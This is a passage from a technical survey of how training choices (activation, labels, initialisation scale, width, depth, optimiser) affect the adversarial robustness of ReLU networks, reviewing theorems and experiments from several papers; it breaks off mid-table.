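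Their experiments support this. With 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, 10 hidden neurons and 1,000 examples, the neurons averaged the centres even though d was far below k¹⁰. The averaging persisted with 50,000 examples, and also when some centres were more than twice as long as others. On the same data, adversarial training of a wider network made the neurons specialise more in single centres and improved robustness considerably. Gradient descent can therefore find a more robust solution for a network of this type, but the ordinary loss does not favour that solution.

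The starting weights must be extremely small. If the unspecified constants are 1, the largest permitted standard deviation for d = 10,000 and k = 100 is 10⁻⁹, compared with 0.01 under LeCun initialisation. This condition seems to matter in practice, because Li and colleagues concluded from experiments that averaging depends on small starting weights and a small step size. The KKT theorems don't require this, but they apply only after extremely long training.

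Near-orthogonality is probably the hardest condition to meet with real images. For k clusters, Frei and colleagues assume that the cosine of the angle between any two centres is at most 1/(10k), or 0.01 for ten clusters. The largest cosine that Li and colleagues tried was 0.009. Pixel values are never negative, so two photographs that are bright in the same places have a much larger cosine than either value.

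The features inside a trained network may be closer to the clustered data the theorem assumes. Li and colleagues took a network already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a small two-layer network, and trained the small network to distinguish two groups of five classes. Each of its neurons responded about equally to all five classes in its own group, as the theorem predicts. This supports the idea that the last layers average over the classes in a group when the features they receive already separate the ten classes, but it does not show that averaging makes the whole network fragile.

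All three theorems also concern networks with a single hidden layer, and it is unproven whether deeper networks average in the same way. The outcome depends on the labels too. Li and colleagues prove that if each label names the cluster instead of only its class, gradient descent on the same inputs learns a separate centre in each neuron.

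## Cases in which standard training does reach a robust network

On clustered data, a ReLU network trained on two class labels averages the cluster centres within each class, which makes it fragile. Changing the activation function or the labels can prevent this without training on adversarial inputs. On one small problem, an ordinary ReLU network does move toward the most robust solution, but so slowly that its robustness depends on the number of training steps.

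### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replace the ReLU with what they call a polynomial ReLU, or pReLU. A hidden neuron with weights w then outputs

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1),

where p is a fixed number of at least 1, and p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. For an input of norm 1, this equals the ReLU output multiplied by cos^(p−1) θ, where θ is the angle between w and x. With p = 3, an input pointing the same way as w keeps its full ReLU output, while an input at 60 degrees to w keeps only a quarter of it.

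Doubling all the weights still multiplies the score by four, so training should still lead to a KKT point. But the proof in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that such points are fragile applies only to ReLU networks.

Min and Vidal use almost the same data as before, with k cluster centres at right angles to one another, but scale the inputs so that every centre has norm 1. The boundary of the averaging network is then 1/√k from each centre, or 0.1 for 100 clusters. The farthest a boundary can be from every centre at once is √2/2, or about 0.71, which is half the distance between two centres.

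If the starting weights are very small, the neurons first turn while staying small, then grow while keeping their directions. While it is turning, a neuron with a positive output weight moves towards a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate it. Each input's coefficient in this sum is p cos^(p−1) θ multiplied by the sign of its label.

Suppose such a neuron has a cosine of 0.6 with one positive centre and 0.3 with another, a ratio of 2 to 1:

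- **With p = 1,** both centres pull equally hard, so the neuron turns towards their average.
- **With p = 2,** they pull in the ratio 2 to 1. The neuron already has this ratio, so the balance between the two centres stays the same.
- **With p = 3,** they pull in the ratio 4 to 1, and the neuron turns towards the centre that it was already closer to.

When p is above 2, the random starting weights therefore influence which centre each neuron learns. A wide network is likely to have a neuron for every centre, much as it covers all four corners in XOR.

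### Why separate centres are not enough

A ReLU network without biases would still be fragile if each neuron learned a single centre. Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, and the input is at a positive centre. The neuron for that centre outputs 1 and the others output 0. An adversary can lower the input's component along that centre by 1/51 and raise its component along each of the 50 negative centres by 1/51. The positive neuron's output and the sum of the negative neurons' outputs are then both 50/51, so the score is zero. This perturbation has length only 1/√51, or about 0.14.

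With p = 2, spreading the perturbation over many centres no longer helps. If the adversary lowers the component along the input's own centre by u and raises the others by v₁, …, v₅₀, the score reaches zero when

v₁² + … + v₅₀² = (1 − u)².

The squared length of the perturbation is then u² + (1 − u)², which is at least 1/2, so the radius is 0.71 however the adversary divides the change. The radius stays at 0.71 with larger p, because small changes to many centres then have even less effect.

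A larger p therefore stops small activations from adding up, which requires p of at least 2, and makes neurons turn towards single centres, which requires p above 2. But if p is too large, the output becomes practically zero for almost every input and training stalls.

### What is proved about pReLU networks

Min and Vidal prove the accuracy and robustness results for two networks they construct explicitly: an averaging ReLU network and a pReLU network with a separate neuron for each cluster centre. Both are almost perfectly accurate if the dimension is large enough relative to the noise and the number of clusters. Although new inputs lie slightly away from the cluster centres, the critical perturbation size is still close to 1/√k for the averaging network and √2/2 for the pReLU network.

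Their theorem about training covers only the turning phase, on a training set that consists of the k centres without noise. A positive neuron that is close to the average of its class moves closer to it if p = 1, and away from it if p is at least 3. The theorem does not show that every centre ends up with a neuron. They conjecture that training from small random weights leads to the averaging network if p = 1, and to the network with separate centres if p is between 3 and some upper limit.

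Later work has confirmed much of this. Li and colleagues proved the ReLU part for fixed output weights. Min and Vidal then proved, in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025), that gradient flow on a pReLU network with one hidden layer finds an optimally robust classifier when the data come from bell-curve clusters with centres at right angles. An optimally robust classifier withstands the largest ℓ2 perturbation that any accurate classifier can withstand.

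### Experiments with pReLU

In their 2024 paper, Min and Vidal tested the conjecture with 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 hidden neurons. They drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷ and repeated training 10 times at each noise level. The trained networks were close to the predicted ones for both p = 1 and p = 3. With 20 clusters, the ReLU network became more fragile, as the 1/√k formula predicts, while the pReLU network remained robust.

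They also trained networks with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST, using He initialisation and the Adam optimiser. They first subtracted the average image from every image and rescaled the results to the same norm. The table shows results averaged over five runs on the usual ten-digit task.

| | p = 1 (ReLU) | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
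| Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ distance 0.05 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ distance 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| Robust accuracy, ℓ2 distance 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| Robust accuracy, ℓ2 distance 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |

The activation matters far more than the seed here. The reported spread between runs is at most 0.7 percentage points, whereas going from p = 1 to p = 4 raises robust accuracy at ℓ∞ distance 0.05 by 40 points. If a network must have 90% robust accuracy at that distance, then judging by the averages and spreads, all five networks with p = 4 pass and none with p = 3 do. Five successes in five runs give a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound of 55% on the true probability of success.

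These figures come from attacks, which may overstate robustness more for pReLU than for ReLU. When p is above 1, the activation's slope is close to zero for a barely active neuron, so a gradient attack gets little information about how to activate that neuron further. A verifier could show how much of the improvement is real. Even if accurate, 63.7% at ℓ∞ distance 0.1 is well below the 92.79% that Tjeng and colleagues certified for an adversarially trained convolutional network.

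The MNIST results are also weak evidence that neurons learn separate centres. The starting weights were not especially small, and p = 2 already brought a large improvement, although in theory this value gives neurons no preference for a single centre. When Min and Vidal trained the same kind of network to separate odd from even digits, a larger p again made it more robust, but the neurons did not learn individual digits. The hidden layer's outputs did vary in more directions when p was larger, and Min and Vidal suspect that this explains the robustness.

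Their last experiment used Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes. They passed the photographs through a network already trained on another dataset, merged the classes into ten arbitrary groups, and trained a pReLU network with 2,000 hidden neurons to predict the group. Both ordinary accuracy and robustness improved as p increased.

### Labels that name the cluster

Li and colleagues keep the ReLU but change the labels. Each training example is labeled with its cluster, and the network has one output per cluster. A few hidden neurons without biases feed each output. A softmax turns the outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Li and colleagues answer the original two-class question by adding the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative ones.

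The gradient of the loss shows why the neurons stop averaging. Let qⱼ be the probability the network gives to cluster j. An example from cluster j pushes output j up with strength 1 − qⱼ, and an example from any other cluster pushes it down with strength qⱼ. With ten clusters, all the probabilities start near 0.1, so the strengths are about 0.9 and 0.1. With class labels, all the positive clusters attract a positive neuron, but with cluster labels, only one cluster attracts it and the rest repel it, including the others in its class.

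With the same data and the same conditions on dimension, training set and starting weights as in their averaging theorem, Li and colleagues prove that each neuron ends up pointing almost exactly at its own centre. With probability tending to 1 as the problem grows, the resulting two-class network is accurate on nearly all new inputs and robust at a radius proportional to the norm of a centre.

A network without biases can be robust here because the softmax exponentiates the outputs, which gives most of the probability to the largest. Small increases in 50 outputs therefore do not add up as they would in a plain sum. They help the adversary at most as much as adding ln 50, or about 3.9, to a single output. This amount becomes insignificant as the outputs grow during training, and in the limit the label depends only on which output is largest. If the network has learned the centres exactly,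 the radius is then 0.71, as for pReLU.

This theorem, too, is about very large problems. The number of training steps must be at least k⁸/η and at most about e^√k, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, where k is the number of clusters and η is the step size. If we also set the unspecified constants to 1 and use the largest permitted step size, the lower limit exceeds the upper one unless there are at least about 100,000 clusters.

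Fitting finer labels does not guarantee robustness either. Li and colleagues construct a network in which the neuron for each cluster responds to its own centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. This network classifies every cluster correctly with almost zero loss, but is about as fragile as the averaging network. Gradient descent avoids this solution, so its implicit bias favours robustness when the labels are finer.

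Li and colleagues compared networks trained with ten labels and with two on synthetic clusters, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two labels were odd and even for MNIST, and two groups of five classes for CIFAR-10. For the images, they trained ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, from scratch. On all three datasets, the network trained with ten labels had higher accuracy under PGD attacks as the perturbation grew. They also cite earlier work in which labels for the parts of an object made recognition more robust.

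These experiments may understate the benefit of finer labels. To get a two-class answer, Li and colleagues summed each group's raw outputs, whereas the theorem sums softmax probabilities. With ten clusters and exactly learned centres, the radius is 0.41 when raw outputs are summed, 0.71 when probabilities are summed after long training, and 0.32 for the averaging network.

Finer labels were not enough on real images, though. The ReLU network in Min and Vidal's table had a separate label for each digit, and its robust accuracy at ℓ∞ distance 0.1 was only 4.0%. Its task was harder than telling odd from even, since an adversary could also succeed by getting one odd digit classified as another. Images of the same digit also differ greatly from one another, so a label for each digit may still be too coarse.

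### A robust limit that takes very long to reach

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study what may be the smallest problem on which this question makes sense. The input is a single number, and there are two training examples, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The network has two ReLU neurons with fixed output weights:

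f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

The network's classification changes at some threshold x*. The robustness margin is the distance from x* to the nearer of the two training examples, which are at −1 and 1, so the best possible margin is 1, at x* = 0.

Gradient flow on the exponential loss (which behaves like the logistic loss when scores are large) provably approaches the best margin whenever it classifies both examples correctly with a low enough loss. The only KKT solution has w₁ = b₁ = b₂ = −w₂, which places the threshold at zero. Ordinary gradient descent with a small fixed step size has the same limit, but for almost all starting weights, its distance from the best margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

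The threshold is x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂) once each neuron is active at just one of the examples, and its slow movement follows from how the weights change:

1. Every step changes w₁ and b₁ by the same amount, so w₁ − b₁ stays constant. Similarly, w₂ + b₂ stays constant.
2. If the biases start at zero, the threshold starts at exactly zero. But the example with the lower signed score has a larger loss and pushes its neuron harder, so the two biases grow at different speeds. Their difference b₂ − b₁ tends to half the starting value of w₁ + w₂, which is almost never zero.
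3. The denominator w₁ − w₂ keeps growing, but each increase lowers the loss and so weakens the next push. It therefore grows only like ln t.

A correct network thus has the best margin before training begins. Training moves the threshold away from zero and then brings it back very slowly.

The table gives step counts, calculated from these update rules, for two sets of starting weights with zero biases and a step size of 0.05. In the typical case, b₂ − b₁ tends to 0.375, about the median for successful runs with He initialisation. In the unbalanced case, it tends to 1, which about 10% of successful runs exceed.

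| | Typical: w₁ = 1.5, w₂ = −0.75 | Unbalanced: w₁ = 3, w₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest margin during training | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Steps until the margin returns to 0.95 | 11,000 | 1.3 billion |
| Steps until the margin returns to 0.99 | about 10¹⁷ | about 7 × 10⁴³ |

At a billion steps per second, 10¹⁷ steps would take about three years.

Smorodinsky and colleagues also prove an explicit lower bound on the number of steps needed to reach a given margin when w₁ starts between 2.7 and 3 and w₂ between −0.5 and 0, with zero biases. With a step size of 0.05, a margin of 0.99 takes more than 16 million steps and one of 0.995 takes more than 7.9 × 10¹⁵. He initialisation produces such starting weights with a probability of only about 1 in 650, which the paper describes as a constant probability.

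### What slow convergence does to the odds

Smorodinsky and colleagues ran gradient descent 10,000 times with He initialisation, and 2,368 runs learned to classify both examples. A run can succeed only if w₁ starts positive and w₂ negative, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one neuron starts inactive on the example it should respond to and, as in XOR, never becomes active there.

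A run with the right signs is more likely to be robust if the required margin is smaller or the training is longer. The distribution of starting weights implies that about 96% of these runs have a margin of at least 0.9 after a million steps, but only about 18% have a margin of at least 0.99. After a trillion steps, the share with a margin of at least 0.99 is still only about 36%, although it approaches 100% as training continues indefinitely. The probability that a run has the right signs and also reaches the required margin within a million steps is therefore about 24% for a margin of 0.9 and 4% for 0.99.

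Smorodinsky and colleagues conclude that gradient descent cannot efficiently optimise the robustness margin even in this minimal network, and they think it very unlikely that larger networks do better. Their conclusion about the minimal network holds for the last few percent of the margin, but a typical successful network keeps at least 92% of the best margin throughout training, which would count as robust by most standards. Their claim about larger networks is an expectation, and results on larger problems could be better or worse. A network that starts fragile and converges to a robust limit could be fragile for most of its training.

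The delay also depends heavily on the starting weights. If both weights in the typical case were a tenth as large, the margin would return to 0.99 after about 650 steps instead of 10¹⁷. The rate would still be 1/ln t, but the initial imbalance would be ten times smaller. Methods that take larger steps as the loss falls might also shorten the delay. They reach the best margin much faster in linear models, but Smorodinsky and colleagues caution that in a ReLU network they may have a different limit or switch neurons off permanently.

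### Architecture, labels or time

With 100 clusters and a required radius of 0.3, for example, an accurate ReLU network trained on two labels has a close to zero probability of being robust. Switching to pReLU or training on cluster labels raises that probability to nearly 1 in theory, while the probability of being accurate stays close to 1. Training the original network for longer would not help, because the network it converges to is also fragile.

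In the two-point problem, more training does raise P(robust given accurate), but P(accurate) remains about a quarter, since failed runs never recover.

Training with cluster labels requires knowing the clusters, which is easy for digits grouped into odd and even but hard for photographs whose subgroups nobody has identified. A pReLU network needs only the ordinary labels, although the proof that it becomes robust assumes that the clusters exist and that their centres are at right angles.

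## Starting scale, width, depth and optimiser

Most engineers use their software's default size for the starting weights. This size can determine how much of the untrained network remains after training, which matters for robustness because untrained networks are usually fragile. Width, depth and the choice of optimiser can also affect robustness, but the evidence for their effects is weaker.

### What the lazy regime leaves behind

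In the lazy regime the weights hardly move from their starting values θ₀, so a straight-line approximation describes the trained network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀),

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. The first term is the function that the network computed before training, and the second is the correction that training adds. Very wide networks with ordinary starting weights come close to this regime, because each weight has to supply only a tiny share of the correction. Very small starting weights prevent it. The outputs then begin near zero, and the weights have to grow many times over before the network can fit its labels.

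Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, write out both terms for a network whose m hidden neurons square their inputs. The hidden weights wⱼ and output weights zⱼ start at random, and training changes only the hidden ones. In the lazy regime the network computes

f(x) = Σ zⱼ(wⱼ·x)² + 2 Σ (wⱼ·x)(aⱼ·x) − c,

where aⱼ is the change in wⱼ multiplied by zⱼ, and c is a trained constant. The task is to predict a quadratic function of d normally distributed inputs from unlimited data. There are no labels to flip, so they measure robustness by the average squared length of the gradient with respect to the input. A steeper function is less robust.

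Their theorem shows that, averaged over the starting weights, the starting term Σ zⱼ(wⱼ·x)² in this network leaves the test error unchanged but adds its own squared gradient to that of the correction. Large starting weights would then make the network less robust without making it less accurate.

The two parts are hard to reconcile. If aⱼ = −zⱼwⱼ/2, the correction exactly cancels the starting term, so training on unlimited data can remove the starting function completely. Dohmatob and Bietti's formula also gives a test error of zero when m is at least d. A network with zero test error equals the target function, so it has the same gradient. However, they report that simulations with 450 inputs matched both parts, which this argument does not explain.

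Their result for a network that trains only its output weights fits the argument better. If training stops early, part of the random starting function remains and, on average, increases error and reduces robustness. That part disappears if training continues to the optimum, but they expect some of it to survive when data are limited, because stopping early often improves accuracy then.

Outside the lazy regime, the starting weights may not matter. For the same task and a similar network with output weights fixed at 1, Dohmatob and Bietti use an earlier theorem to show that gradient descent almost surely approaches the best function that m neurons can represent. If m is at least d, that function is the target itself. Narrower networks can be flatter, but only by being less accurate, because the test error and the squared gradient, each divided by its natural scale, add up to 1. An accurate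 network is therefore as steep as the target, whatever its starting weights.

### Directions in which the data never vary

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study a case in which training cannot remove the random component. Their inputs have d coordinates but all lie in a subspace of d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ directions perpendicular to every input. For example, a pixel that is black in every image gives one such direction.

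The network is N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x), with m hidden neurons. Each output weight uᵢ is set randomly to 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed. The hidden weights start with variance 1/d, where d is the input dimension, which is LeCun initialisation. The gradient for wᵢ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in the subspace that contains them. Training therefore never changes ŵᵢ, the part of wᵢ at right angles to that subspace. This holds even outside the lazy regime, because the rest of wᵢ can move any distance without affecting ŵᵢ.

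The leftover weights have no effect on ordinary inputs, because ŵᵢ·x = 0 for every x in the subspace, but an adversary can move an input out of the subspace. If k neurons are active at x, a small shift δ perpendicular to the subspace changes the score by g·δ, where g is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the active neurons. Each of the ℓ coordinates of g is a sum of k independent random terms with variance 1/(md), so the length of g is about √(kℓ/(md)).

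Melamed and colleagues prove that the length of g is at least 1/√2 times this value, except with probability e^(−ℓ/16). For MNIST, they find that 86 directions carry 90% of the variance in the images. If the images lay exactly in the space spanned by those directions, ℓ would be 784 − 86 = 698 and the failure probability would be about 10⁻¹⁹. A different seed would change the direction of g but almost never make it much shorter.

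With half of the neurons active, g has a length of about 0.67. By the straight-line estimate, an input with a score of 1 is about 1.5 from the decision boundary, which is about 5% of the input's norm if that norm is 28. Longer training raises the score while g stays roughly the same size, so the boundary moves farther from the input, but scores grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the training time.

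Melamed and colleagues prove separately that a short shift along a single direction flips the label of any input in the subspace, if enough neurons are active for that input. This needs its own proof because neurons can switch on or off as the input moves, so a steep gradient doesn't guarantee a flip. The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). With 784 input dimensions, that allows at most three hidden neurons, and for ℓ = 698 the guarantee holds with a probability of about 82%. The gradient result has no such width limit.

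### Why smaller starting weights and weight decay help

Suppose the hidden weights start with standard deviation β instead of 1/√d. A short calculation gives a minimum length for any perturbation at right angles to the data that flips the label:

1. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. A shift δ therefore changes the score by at most 1/√m times the sum of |ŵᵢ·δ| over all the neurons.
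2. Each ŵᵢ is β times a vector of standard normal draws, and training never changes it. The largest possible change in the score is therefore β‖δ‖C, where C depends on the random draws but not on β.
3. To flip the label, the change must be at least as large as the score, so ‖δ‖ must be at least |N(x)|/(βC).

If β is ten times smaller, the guaranteed distance is ten times larger for the same score. For wide layers, C is at most about √m + √ℓ. With 100 hidden neurons and ℓ = 698, an input with a score of 1 has a guaranteed distance of 0.77 at the standard scale and 7.7 at a tenth of that scale. The straight-line estimate rises from 1.5 to 15, which is more than half the length of an input with norm 28.

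Weight decay has the same effect. It adds λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss, which shrinks every weight towards zero. Nothing else changes ŵᵢ, so each step with step size η multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, and after T steps it is (1 − ηλ)^T times its starting value. With ηλ = 0.0001, about 23,000 steps make it ten times smaller. The weights inside the subspace shrink too, but there the gradient of the rest of the loss counteracts the shrinkage when the network starts to fit the data less well.

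Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights and weight decay on two very small problems, 7 points on a line in the plane and 25 points on a plane in three dimensions. Each remedy moved the decision boundary away from the data. They also trained a three-layer network on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions and attacked 200 images with PGD. Smaller starting weights in the first layer meant the attack needed larger perturbations when it could move anywhere or only at right angles to the subspace containing the data, but made almost no difference when it had to stay within that subspace.

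A small starting scale does not guarantee a robust network. Li and colleagues trained ReLU networks on clustered data from extremely small starting weights, and the networks were still fragile because the adversarial perturbation combines the cluster centres, which lie within the span of the data.

Real images also do not lie exactly in a small subspace. The 86 directions for MNIST leave out 10% of the variance, as do the 98 directions that Melamed and colleagues count for CIFAR-10. Images vary a little in the remaining directions, so training slightly changes the weights in those directions, whereas in the limiting case that the theorem describes it never changes them.

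### Width and depth

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, study how robustness changes as a ReLU network gets wider or deeper. They measure the first-order change in the output under a random input perturbation of length at most ε, averaged over inputs, perturbations and, in the lazy regime, starting weights. A larger value means a less stable network.

This is average rather than worst-case robustness, and random perturbations usually do much less damage than adversarial ones. The result is also averaged over starting weights, so it cannot show how much robustness varies between seeds or what share of them lead to robust networks.

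For lazy training, Zhu and colleagues prove upper bounds on this average instability divided by ε. In the table, L is the number of layers, m the width, d the number of inputs and o the number of outputs. The bounds also contain unspecified constants.

| Starting weights | Upper bound | Effect of more layers |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | [√(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d)] × (1/√2)^(L−2) | Helps |
| He | √(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d) | Hurts |
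| Neural-tangent | √(L³m/o) · e^(−m/L³) + 1 | Hurts |

The neural-tangent version in the table uses variance 2/m in the hidden layers. This differs from the scaling of Jacot and colleagues, which gives the same kind of starting network as LeCun initialisation.

The width m appears in the product √m · e^(−m/L³), which rises until m = L³/2 and then falls towards zero. Taken literally, the formula puts the turning point at 32 neurons per layer for four layers and 500 for ten. Zhu and colleagues conclude that extra width hurts while a network is under-parameterised, with too few weights for its data, and helps once it is over-parameterised. But the formula's turning point depends only on depth, not on the number of training examples.

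Under He initialisation, the bound depends on depth only if the network is not too wide. For ten layers, 784 inputs and ten outputs, the term containing the depth is about 13 at width 1,024, far above the constant term of 0.11. At width 16,384, the depth term is practically zero.

The theorem alone does not prove that depth hurts, because an upper bound can rise while the quantity it limits stays the same or falls. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained fully connected networks on MNIST, with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384. At every depth, instability first rose and then fell as the networks got wider. It increased with depth under He initialisation and decreased with depth under LeCun initialisation.

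The benefit of depth under LeCun initialisation may come mostly from smaller outputs and have little to do with the decision boundary. These networks have no biases, so doubling the input doubles the output, and it follows that the output at x equals x·∇f(x). Because the theory assumes inputs of norm 1, the norm of the gradient is at least the absolute value of the output at any depth. But the factor (1/√2)^(L−2) makes the LeCun bound 16 times smaller for ten layers than for two at large width, and the bound keeps shrinking with depth. A deep enough network can therefore satisfy it only if its outputs are close to zero.

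Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks are difficult to train from LeCun initialisation, as He and colleagues found with 30 layers. Extra depth could therefore lower the measured instability but also lower P(accurate), so the probability of reaching a network that is both accurate and robust would not improve.

Their theorem outside the lazy regime has a similar weakness. It covers networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights, and its bound on instability always falls as width grows. But the theorem applies only early in training. For very wide networks, the bound is so small that the outputs must still be near zero, which means the network hasn't yet learned its labels. On MNIST, small starting weights gave much lower instability than He initialisation, which fits the subspace result. The MNIST result would be better evidence if the instability measure also took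 the size of the score into account.

### Comparing starting distributions

Robustness under attack is closer to the quantity of interest. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, trained networks from several starting distributions and then attacked them. They also prove a bound. If an adversary moves the input by at most ε, the output of a network with T layers changes by at most

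ε × the product over layers i of (2^t ‖W₀⁽ⁱ⁾‖ + 2^(t+1) ‖W*⁽ⁱ⁾‖),

where t is the number of training steps, W₀⁽ⁱ⁾ the starting weights of layer i, and W*⁽ⁱ⁾ the weights towards which training converges.

The proof uses the fact that a layer can stretch a perturbation by at most the norm of its weight matrix, so a network can stretch it by at most the product of its layers' norms. If the loss is smooth and the step size is small enough, each step of gradient descent can at most double a norm, apart from a term that depends on W*. The bound therefore grows with the size of the starting weights and the number of training steps.

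The bound is too large to be useful for realistic training, since 2^t is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ after 300 steps. Ennadir and colleagues note that it can grow more slowly with smaller step sizes, and that the influence of the starting weights fades if the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single minimum), which a neural network's loss generally is not. The bound suggests that larger starting weights could be harmful, but confirming this requires experiments.

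Most of Ennadir and colleagues' experiments use graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. An adversary can add or remove links instead of changing pixels. They trained two-layer networks on the citation datasets Cora and CiteSeer, repeated each experiment ten times, and let the attacks change 10% to 40% of the links.

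They varied the size of the starting weights using normal distributions, uniform distributions, and orthogonal matrices, whose columns are at right angles to one another. Larger starting weights made the attacks more successful in all three cases. With normal distributions, the gap between small and large starting weights was 5 to 15 percentage points when the attack changed 30% or 40% of the links.

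The gap was much larger for an ordinary neural network on MNIST. Ennadir and colleagues compared uniform, orthogonal, He and Xavier initialisation, the last of which sets the variance of a layer's weights from both its number of inputs and its number of outputs. Accuracy without an attack was similar for all four, but under a PGD attack with ε = 0.1 it differed by about 60 percentage points between the best and the worst.

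This is the most direct evidence here that the starting distribution changes P(robust given accurate). If the required robust accuracy lies between the averages for two starting distributions, nearly all runs from one might pass while nearly all runs from the other fail. But the averages do not show how many runs passed.

Training length also mattered, though its effect on the odds depended on the task. On Cora and CiteSeer, accuracy under attack rose to a peak and then declined, while ordinary accuracy levelled off. Stopping near the peak gave a more robust network with little loss of ordinary accuracy. In the two-point problem of Smorodinsky and colleagues, by contrast, the margin dips early and recovers with more training.

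### Plain and adaptive gradient descent

Plain gradient descent uses the same step size for every weight. Adaptive methods such as Adam, RMSprop and Adagrad adjust the step size for each weight based on its gradients so far, so weights with small gradients can move about as fast as weights with large ones. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) gives an example where this makes a linear classifier much less robust.

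One feature in the example equals the label. Two others are always 1, and each training example also has one or five features that are zero in all the other examples. With 50 training examples in each class, plain gradient descent gives the label feature a weight about a hundred times as large as any other, because every example pushes it in the same direction. Adaptive methods give all 303 features weights of the same size, so an adversary can flip the label of a correctly classified new input by changing each feature by 0.01. For the classifier from plain gradient descent, this takes a change of about 0.25 per feature.

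However, the adaptive classifier is not accurate. It labels every new input positive, so its accuracy equals the share of positive inputs. The example shows that the optimiser can change the solution, but it does not compare two accurate classifiers. The analysis also does not use random starting weights. The adaptive methods start at zero. Plain gradient descent starts at a weighted sum of the training inputs, and it reaches the same solution from any such sum.

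Khoury then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with five optimisers. The table shows accuracy under attack after standard training, averaged over a range of perturbation sizes starting at zero, with a maximum possible score of 1. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is plain gradient descent on random batches, and momentum carries part of each step into the next.

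| Optimiser | MNIST, ℓ∞ | MNIST, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.22 | **0.49** | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.26 | 0.48 | **0.06** | 0.15 |
| Adam | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| RMSprop | **0.33** | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Adagrad | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.04 | **0.19** |

An adaptive method has the best score in two of the four columns, and SGD, with or without momentum, has the best score in the other two. The largest advantage is for RMSprop on MNIST, where its network still classified 22% of images correctly at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2, compared with 7% for Adam. Khoury concludes that non-adaptive methods consistently produce more robust networks, but the evidence comes mainly from adversarial training, where SGD, with or without momentum, had or tied for the best score in all four comparisons.

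Each entry in the table comes from a single trained network, so a difference of 0.02 could easily be due to the seed. Khoury chose the step size and momentum for each optimiser to give the most robust network on separate validation images. The scores therefore show roughly how robust a network each optimiser can produce when tuned for robustness. Tuning only for ordinary accuracy would probably produce a less robust one.

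## The theorem that a fixed architecture cannot be both accurate and stable

The starting weights and the optimiser can affect the odds of a robust network only if the architecture can represent one. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2025, first posted in 2021), Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić prove that for some classification problems, given enough data, every ReLU network of a given size is either inaccurate or unstable, although some larger network is both accurate and stable. At the given size, the probability of training an accurate and stable network is therefore zero for any starting weights and any training method, including adversarial training.

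### What the theorem states

The inputs have d ≥ 2 coordinates between 0 and 1, and a target function f gives each input the label 0 or 1. The theorem holds for infinitely many such functions, and the order of the choices matters:

1. Choose one of these functions, a norm and a perturbation size ε, however small.
2. For that ε, there are infinitely many suitable probability distributions over the inputs. Choose one.
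3. Choose the widths N₁, N₂, … of the hidden layers, a failure probability p, and the number q of examples that the adversary has to fool.
4. Draw r training and s test examples independently. Their total, r + s, must be at least C times the larger of p⁻³ and (q(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)⋯)^(3/2), where C is a fixed constant.

With probability above 1 − p, the following are then all true:

- Some network of the chosen size classifies every training and test example correctly. It also minimises any loss that is zero exactly when all outputs equal the labels, such as the mean squared error.
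- For every network of the chosen size, one perturbation shorter than ε gives wrong answers on at least q of the examples. It changes at most two coordinates.
- If ε is at most (C × max(r, s)/p)⁻⁴, a larger network is correct at every example and everywhere within ℓ∞ distance ε of it.

The theorem's probability is over the data, not the random seed. The fragility claim covers every setting of the weights, so it does not depend on the loss or on whether the network was trained.

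### A shortcut through infinitely many stripes

The simplest target function depends only on the first coordinate, x₁. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into stripes with boundaries at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, with alternating labels. Each stripe contains one possible input, whose second coordinate, x₂, is 0 if the label is 0 and a small number δ if the label is 1. With the ℓ∞ norm, δ is ε/2. Any other coordinates are zero.

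| Stripe | Range of x₁ | Input (x₁, x₂) | Label | Share of samples |
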